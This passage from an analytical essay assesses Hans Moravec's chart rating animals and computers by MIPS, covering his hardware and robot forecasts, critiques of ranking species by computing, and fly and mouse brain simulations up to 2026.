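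Some of Moravec's forecasts for particular products came true, though late. In *Robots*, a set of slides for a talk, he expected that by 2010 a small vacuum cleaner would map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dustbag. Such vacuum cleaners are ordinary products in 2026, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. A single robot that can do almost any household chore is still not an everyday product, even though home computers passed the lizard's highest rating long ago.

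Some of the abilities that Moravec assigned to his last generation of robots came early. Language models reason abstractly, write programs and hold conversations without going through a lizardlike or mouselike stage. Moravec had partly expected this. In 1991 he wrote that ordinary reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in 40 years, while robots slowly acquired perception and movement. But he thought these programs would get their understanding of everyday life from the robots' simulations of the world, whereas language models got much of theirs from text.

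In the 1999 article, Moravec described what would prove him wrong. He wrote that if more computing power does not lead to humanlike minds, people will eventually find animal or human skills that robots cannot acquire even with enough power to match the whole brain. The missing household robot and the missing artificial bee are possible examples, but neither is decisive, since the software may need more time and Moravec set no limit on how long it could take.

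### Later users

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known later versions of the price graph, marking the levels of an insect, a mouse and a human brain on a curve of computing power per $1,000. His graphs keep Moravec's basic idea but show fewer animals.

A robot developer named Bret used the scale to place his own hardware. In *You Are Here (Update)* (2018), he recalls a 2005 blog post in which he marked a new processor, capable of about 200 billion FLOP/s, at the level of a mouse. In 2018 he added a point labelled "You Are Here" between monkey and human for Nvidia's Xavier, a $1,299 computer that performed 30 trillion operations per second. Both positions fit Moravec's ratings if one operation counts as one instruction. The 2005 processor would have 200,000 MIPS, twice the mouse's rating, and the Xavier would have 30 million MIPS, which is between the monkey's 5 million and the human's 100 million.

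His graph was almost certainly one of the computing-over-time graphs, because a commenter complained that it involved dollars and used it to calculate that a machine should have matched a bee in the 1990s. The speed-and-memory chart shows neither prices nor years.

Bret explained the animal ratings differently from Moravec. He wrote that they came from the computing needed to do the work of the first part of the visual cortex, scaled up by brain weight, and he called the scaling a "leap of faith". He was probably misremembering the method, because he gave no numbers for the cortex and his positions match the ratings that Moravec got from the retina. His account therefore probably doesn't give Moravec's figures the independent support that a separate calculation would.

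He expected to use the Xavier to label every pixel of an image with the object it belonged to, 100 times a second. This is an impressive visual skill, but a small part of what a monkey can do. His two points show how much computing a robot could carry, but they are weak evidence of how intelligent it was.

### The price of a human brain's computing

Moravec predicted in 1998 that before 2030, home computers costing about $1,000 would have the 100 million MIPS needed to match a human brain.

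Ordinary processors fell behind this forecast. The 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots* lists an Apple laptop with more than 500 MIPS at $1,600, and the 2008 version lists its successor with about 10,000 MIPS at $1,099. Computing per dollar had therefore grown about 29-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every 22 months instead of every 12 as Moravec had expected. At the slower rate, $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in about 2033.

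Graphics processors, which perform thousands of similar calculations at once, brought computing power back in line with Moravec's forecast. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, has a peak speed of about 56 trillion FLOP/s in standard single precision. Counting each operation as one instruction gives about 56 million MIPS, just over half of Moravec's target with five years to go. The card's peak is above 100 trillion FLOP/s in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

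Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect and one of the 1998 commentators, guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue without limiting it to chess. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware was sometimes useful but thought its advantage might be "fleeting".

Using peak speed makes the result look better than it is, because it assumes that all of a chip's arithmetic units are busy all the time. Programs that have to wait for data run much more slowly, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine. His own MIPS figures came from benchmarks that also tested memory, so they were closer to what a typical program would achieve. The $999 price also excludes the computer that the card needs.

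Memory is a bigger problem, and the price graph doesn't show it. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, while Moravec rated the human brain at 100 million. On the speed-and-memory chart, the card would be almost level with the human brain but more than a division to its left. It could go through its memory in about a 3,500th of a second, much like Deep Blue.

The target itself may not be right. The card reaches only about one-eighteenth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in 2020) gave a 30% chance that hardware could already match the brain's computing at a similar running cost, a 45% chance that this would happen by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

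Hardware that can run a humanlike program may still be far too weak to train one. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he wrote that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. Companies now develop and distribute AI models this way, but he greatly underestimated the computing involved. By 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer with the power Moravec assigned to humans would take over 30,000 years to perform that many, and a factory machine 1,000 times faster would take over 30 years.

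### The dispute over 2010

Yudkowsky's dialogue opens in 1988 with Moravec announcing that *Mind Children* predicts that "strong AI", meaning AI that matches human intelligence, will arrive around 2010. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page drawn from the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats the claim as fact.

The 2010 date in *Mind Children* is a forecast for hardware. Moravec wrote that a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. That section is headed "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which points to 2028, and the publisher's description also says "within forty years". The book also describes a robot that will work alongside people in half a century, or about 2038, with far better reasoning than ours and similar perception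 and movement.

Yudkowsky's date depends on the assumption that AI would arrive as soon as any computer was powerful enough. Moravec expected AI only once powerful computers were cheap, because researchers could not afford supercomputers. In 1998 he asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Another commentator, David Villa, suggested that it would be worth the money just to prove it possible. Moravec replied that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody with that much money saw the need.

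Moravec's other statements help explain the confusion. In the 1970s he tied his forecasts to very large machines, and *Intelligent Machines* concluded that the millionfold gap between computers and brains could be closed in ten years. He later explained that this would have taken an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. In 1998 he told Villa that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020", although the publisher's description of *Robot*, published that year, gives 2040 for human-level machines. In 2004 he also misremembered the *Mind Children* forecast, giving the price of the personal computer as $10,000 instead of $1,000.

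The supercomputer forecast itself was correct. A footnote in Yudkowsky's dialogue says the hardware arrived in 2008, but Moravec reported in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations per second. One of them, which Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers, cost about $6 million, well under the $10 million he had allowed.

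## Whether an animal can be equated with an amount of computing

### The missing bee

Personal computers reached insect ratings in the 1990s, but nobody had a machine that could do what a bee does. A reader using the name Hey Skipper raised this objection in a comment on *You Are Here (Update)*, Bret's post about his robot hardware. He wrote that if computing speed corresponds to intelligence, a computer of the mid-1990s should have matched a bee, which can fly, search for the right pollen, gather it, return to the hive and tell the other bees where it came from. By 2018 computers were about a thousand times faster but still could not match a bee.

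His date fits a fly better than a bee. A bee has about a million neurons, which at a thousandth of a MIPS each makes 1,000 MIPS, and personal computers reached that speed around 2000. This difference of a few years doesn't affect the objection.

Bret replied that Skipper could not fly around and make honey either, and that this did not make him less intelligent than a bee. That is a fair point about intelligence, but the chart is about whether a computer could imitate the bee.

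Wiley had raised the same problem in 2008, when his desktop computer had about 10,000 MIPS, a hundred times the figure he used for a spider. He did not think computers failed to behave like insects because they lacked an insect's body. He expected that leading AI researchers would not know how to program a perfect robotic housefly with a 2008 processor inside. He would also have accepted a simulated insect in a virtual world, but he knew of none that behaved like a real one.

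The two critics disagreed about what was missing. Skipper thought that intelligence does not come from binary machines. He accepted that a computer could copy the processing of light or sound, but called it fantasy to extend this to the rest of the brain. The lack of a machine bee does not establish his view, because the lack of a suitable program would also explain it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) makes the more modest point that brains do no arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any rating of their computing power involves a translation, and the exact timing of signals or the chemistry around a neuron can affect the result.

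Wiley thought the missing part was the algorithm. He imagined a visitor from thirty years in the future programming a 2008 computer to act like an insect. The chart's definition allows the same explanation, because a rating assumes the best possible program, which perhaps nobody has written yet. Moravec worded the caption to a later graph more loosely, describing the animals as those whose behaviour "should be within reach" of computers with that many MIPS.

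There is some reason to think an insect's program would be short. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, observed that insects seem to be hardwired from birth and that a genome of a few hundred million bits (a few tens of megabytes) is enough to specify the connections of their hundred thousand neurons. But a program's length is a poor guide to how fast a computer has to run it.

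If an animal's rating is the computing power that the best possible program would need to imitate it, nobody can check the rating without that program. Suppose someone writes a program that convincingly imitates a bee and needs 5,000 MIPS. The bee's rating is then at most 5,000 MIPS, but it could be far lower, because a better programmer might manage with less. If everyone who tries to imitate a bee with 1,000 MIPS fails, a program that can do it may still exist. It is therefore much easier to find evidence for lowering a rating than for raising it.

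Wiley expected most ratings to fall. He argued that evolution cannot undo its early mistakes, and gave the example of the vertebrate retina, which sits behind its own nerves, so that light has to pass through them and each eye has a blind spot. He thought brains carry out poor algorithms very well, and that imitating a fly might take only a small fraction of 100 MIPS. The definition also does not specify how close the imitation has to be. A program that passes for a bee for one minute presumably needs less computing power than one that could keep a colony fed all summer.

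### Duch's objection and the mouse

Wlodzislaw Duch, a physicist at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, made a broader criticism in the 1998 commentary to which Hanson also contributed. He was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but the project had achieved little. Duch listed problems that he doubted speed or memory would solve, including how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and how to give a machine common sense. Speed was "just one necessary condition", and the proper structure was the other. Finding that structure had been relatively simple for chess, but it was much harder for Go and harder still for everyday thinking.

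Moravec answered that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers believed. "Could a mouse achieve human intelligence?" he asked. A human brain is only a thousand times the size of a mouse's, but he estimated that it was a hundred million times as powerful as a computer.

The mouse example supports the claim that human thought requires a large enough brain, which Duch had already granted, but it does not show that a large enough machine would think. The example also assumes that a mouse cannot think like a human because its brain is too small, when its brain is also organised differently from ours.

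Moravec's better answer was that engineers would find the structure much as evolution did. Evolution reached human intelligence through small steps, each useful to the animal that had it. He expected engineers to find a similar path by trial and error, and to "cheat" by looking at the biological answers now and then. The game of Go fits both views. AlphaGo beat a world-class player in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves. It needed both a structure that chess programs lacked and a great deal of computing for training.

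### Whales, crows and bees

The mouse argument relies on brain size as a guide to ability, but several animals are exceptions. At Moravec's 67,000 MIPS per gram, a sperm whale's brain of about 8 kilograms is rated at over 500 million MIPS, five times the human rating. A cow's brain weighs more than 400 grams and is rated at about 28 million. A New Caledonian crow's brain weighs 7 or 8 grams and is rated at half a million, but these crows make hooked tools from twigs and cows do not.

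Moravec knew many of these cases. In his 1978 essay, which plots the sperm whale at the top, he wrote that elephants in India usually learn 500 commands, and that some had stuffed their bells with mud before stealing bananas at night. Crows and ravens can recognise up to seven objects without counting, compared with three or four for humans. He also described a film in which an octopus faces a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl many times, returns to its lair, then comes out and pulls the cork. He did not insist that humans were individually the cleverest animals, and he credited our dominance to culture.

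In the same essay, Moravec claims that every animal with near-human intelligence has about a hundred billion neurons. His own examples make that threshold doubtful, because he ranked some birds with the highest mammals, and no bird has anywhere near that many neurons.

Later researchers could count neurons much more accurately. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times as many as in a human. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. An elephant ranks above a human by brain weight and total neurons, but well below by neurons in the cortex.

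Counting only neurons in the cortex puts elephants below humans, as expected, but not all whales. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimates that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice the human figure. Birds rank higher by neuron count than by brain weight. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports about 2 billion neurons in a raven's 14-gram brain. Moravec's neuron rule gives the raven 2 million MIPS, while his weight rule gives it about 1 million.

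The two rules differ more for bees. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, which is equivalent to 67 MIPS by weight and 1,000 MIPS by number of neurons. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola et al., 2017) reports behavior that no one would expect from either figure. Bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee, and many then used a ball closer to the target than the one they had seen it move.

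The ratings could still be right. Imitating a sperm whale may take an enormous amount of computing because the whale has a huge body to control and hunts by sound, even if it is no better than a person at solving problems. But if so, a high rating doesn't indicate general ability, and Moravec's answer to Duch is much weaker.

### Ranking species on one ladder

Comparative psychologists have a more general objection to ranking animals. In *Scala naturae*, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell (1969) criticised colleagues who compared a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey as though each were an earlier stage of the next. Cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats. Living species are on separate branches, and each has been evolving for as long as the others, so a series of them cannot show how intelligence developed.

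Moravec's four robot generations, from lizardlike to humanlike, seem to place animals in a single line, although he drew evolution as a branching tree in 1978 and pointed out that octopuses and birds had evolved intelligence separately from mammals. He needed only a rough order of difficulty for engineers to follow, but a single line of animals cannot supply one, because lizards and monkeys each have skills the other lacks.

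This criticism does not invalidate the speed axis itself, because animals can be ranked by speed whatever their ancestry, just as they can be ranked by weight. The error is to treat this ranking as one of general intelligence, or as a sequence that every mind has to pass through.

### Simulated flies

In the 1990s nobody could compare a fly's rating with a working model of its brain. Researchers have since mapped the neurons and connections of the adult fruit fly in a diagram called a connectome. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a connectome to build a program with about 140,000 model neurons. Each one adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. They used the model to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the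 predictions.

In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted a larger version, with 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, onto one reprogrammable chip. The chip updates every neuron 10,000 times a second, and each update takes roughly ten arithmetic steps, so each neuron needs about 100,000 steps a second. This is a hundred times Moravec's allowance of 1,000. The total is about 17,000 MIPS, not counting the work of delivering signals between neurons. An ordinary processor running at the chip's 80 million cycles a second could not keep up, but Ye's purpose-built circuits update 42 neurons at once.

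The chip normally keeps pace with a living fly, whereas ordinary software simulating the 140,000-neuron brain runs 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time. But Ye's test was very unlike a fly's life. The network received images of handwritten digits, and a separately trained program identified the digits from the network's activity with 87% accuracy.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer imitation of an animal. The researchers connected a network of similar size to a simulated fly body without training any part of it. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of the network's sensory neurons, and the firing of its leg neurons moved the legs. In arenas with walls, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number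 of connections, and 2% when they replayed the leg commands with the senses switched off. The measured wiring therefore contributes a lot to this behaviour.

The imitation is still partial. Outside the body, only seven of the fifteen pathways the researchers tested behaved as they do in a living fly. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one part of the model's brain, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers weakened one class of connection.

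A better-known virtual fly relied more on components from outside its brain model. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of it walking to food, grooming and eating. Some people online called it an upload, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) criticised the claim. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of its more than 1,000 output neurons, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

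### A simulated mouse cortex

The gap between the ratings and actual models is far larger for mammals. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model tracks electrical signals along the branches of each cell (University of Electro-Communications, 2025, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*). GeekWire (2025) reports that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute.

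*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulation's estimated speed as 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s, less than 2% of Fugaku's peak. The simulation would have to run 32 times faster, at about 230 quadrillion FLOP/s, to keep up with a living mouse. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is 230 billion MIPS, compared with Moravec's 100,000 for a mouse. Moravec's figure is for the whole animal, while the simulation covers only the cortex, which has about a seventh of the brain's neurons.

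The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends more on the model's level of detail than on which animal it represents. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimated that simulating a fly's brain would take a billion FLOP/s with simple neurons and 1.2 million times as much with detailed ones. The detailed simulation would need twelve times the computing power that Moravec assigned to a human.

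| Model | Neurons | Speed for real time | Moravec's rating | Model compared with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, 2018 estimate | Simple | 1,000 MIPS | 100 MIPS | 10 times |
| Fly, Ye | Simple | about 17,000 MIPS | 100 MIPS | 170 times |
| Fly, 2018 estimate | Detailed | 1.2 billion MIPS | 100 MIPS | 12 million times |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Detailed | about 230 billion MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 2.3 million times |

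Feng and colleagues simulated a human-brain-scale network of 86 billion simplified neurons at 24.44 quadrillion FLOP/s. That is only about three times the computing speed of the mouse simulation, although neither figure accounts for how much slower than a real brain each simulation ran.

Moravec's memory estimates look closer to the figures from synapse counts. If each synapse takes one byte, as he assumed, the 36 to 50 million synapses in the fly models need 36 to 50 megabytes. His usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS would give a fly 100 megabytes. The mouse cortex needs 26,000 megabytes at one byte per synapse, and the ratio gives the whole mouse 100,000. The agreement depends on one byte per synapse being enough, and counting synapses can't show whether it is.

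### Why copying costs more than imitating

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the writer's style, but it would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary omits. Moravec's ratings require only that a machine match an animal's behaviour. The fly and mouse models are meant to copy the brain's internal workings, which makes them attempts at emulation, although most researchers call them simulations.

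Copying a brain can waste an enormous amount of computing. To emulate a person multiplying two numbers, a computer has to update billions of neurons many thousands of times, including all those that serve sight and balance. A calculator finds the same answer in a few steps. An efficient imitation of a fly could leave out any cell activity that never affects what the fly does.

Moravec quantified a similar trade-off in 1978. He estimated that matching human vision would take 100,000 PDP-10 computers running tightly written code, or 10 to 100 times as many in a slower programming language. If engineers rebuilt the computers' components specially for vision, one machine might be enough. The same task could require anywhere from one machine to ten million, depending on how much effort went into the design.

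So a model that needs two million times the rated computing neither refutes nor supports the rating, because a more efficient program might close the gap but nobody has found one. A complete emulation would set an upper limit on the computing needed, but the mouse model is far from complete. It cannot rewire its own connections and lacks the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The fly models are the best prospect for a test. If one came to behave like a fly in most situations, programmers could simplify it step by step and see how far the computing fell before it stopped behaving like a fly.

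### Where the AI of 2026 belongs

The place of today's AI systems on the chart depends on the task used to rate them. A rating based on mathematics would put them above any human, because they prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Robots still lag behind animals at some physical tasks, so a rating based on climbing a tree would put an AI system below a squirrel.

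Moravec had already encountered the problem when he gave Deep Blue one rating for chess and a far lower one for everything else. In *Mind Children* he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. A single point on the chart can stand for all of an animal's skills because they come together in one body, but engineers can build a machine with mathematical skill and none of the others.

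The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, often compared AI with cats. In a 2024 interview with Christopher Mims of *The Wall Street Journal* (*This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*), he argued that cats understand the physical world, remember and plan in ways that language models did not. This is partly out of date, since AI agents now plan and finish software projects that would take a skilled person days, but his point about the physical world has held up better. A lack of computing power probably doesn't explain that gap, since Moravec's figures give a cat's 30-gram brain about 2 million MIPS, a small fraction of what one good graphics card can do. Network size probably doesn't explain it either, at least for insects. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) notes that a fly's connectome has fewer neurons and synapses than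 many artificial networks already in use.

Some researchers compare AI with animals by testing both on the same kinds of problem, which doesn't require estimating their computing power in MIPS. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) adapted experiments from animal psychology to a virtual arena. To get food, a program might have to move around a transparent barrier or remember a reward that had rolled out of sight. No animals were tested in the arena, so the comparison with them is indirect.

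*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared children aged six to ten with programs from the Animal-AI competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) tested language models in the same environment, and children outperformed them too. Those models are now two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method can still measure each ability separately, whereas Moravec's chart gives each animal or machine only one point.
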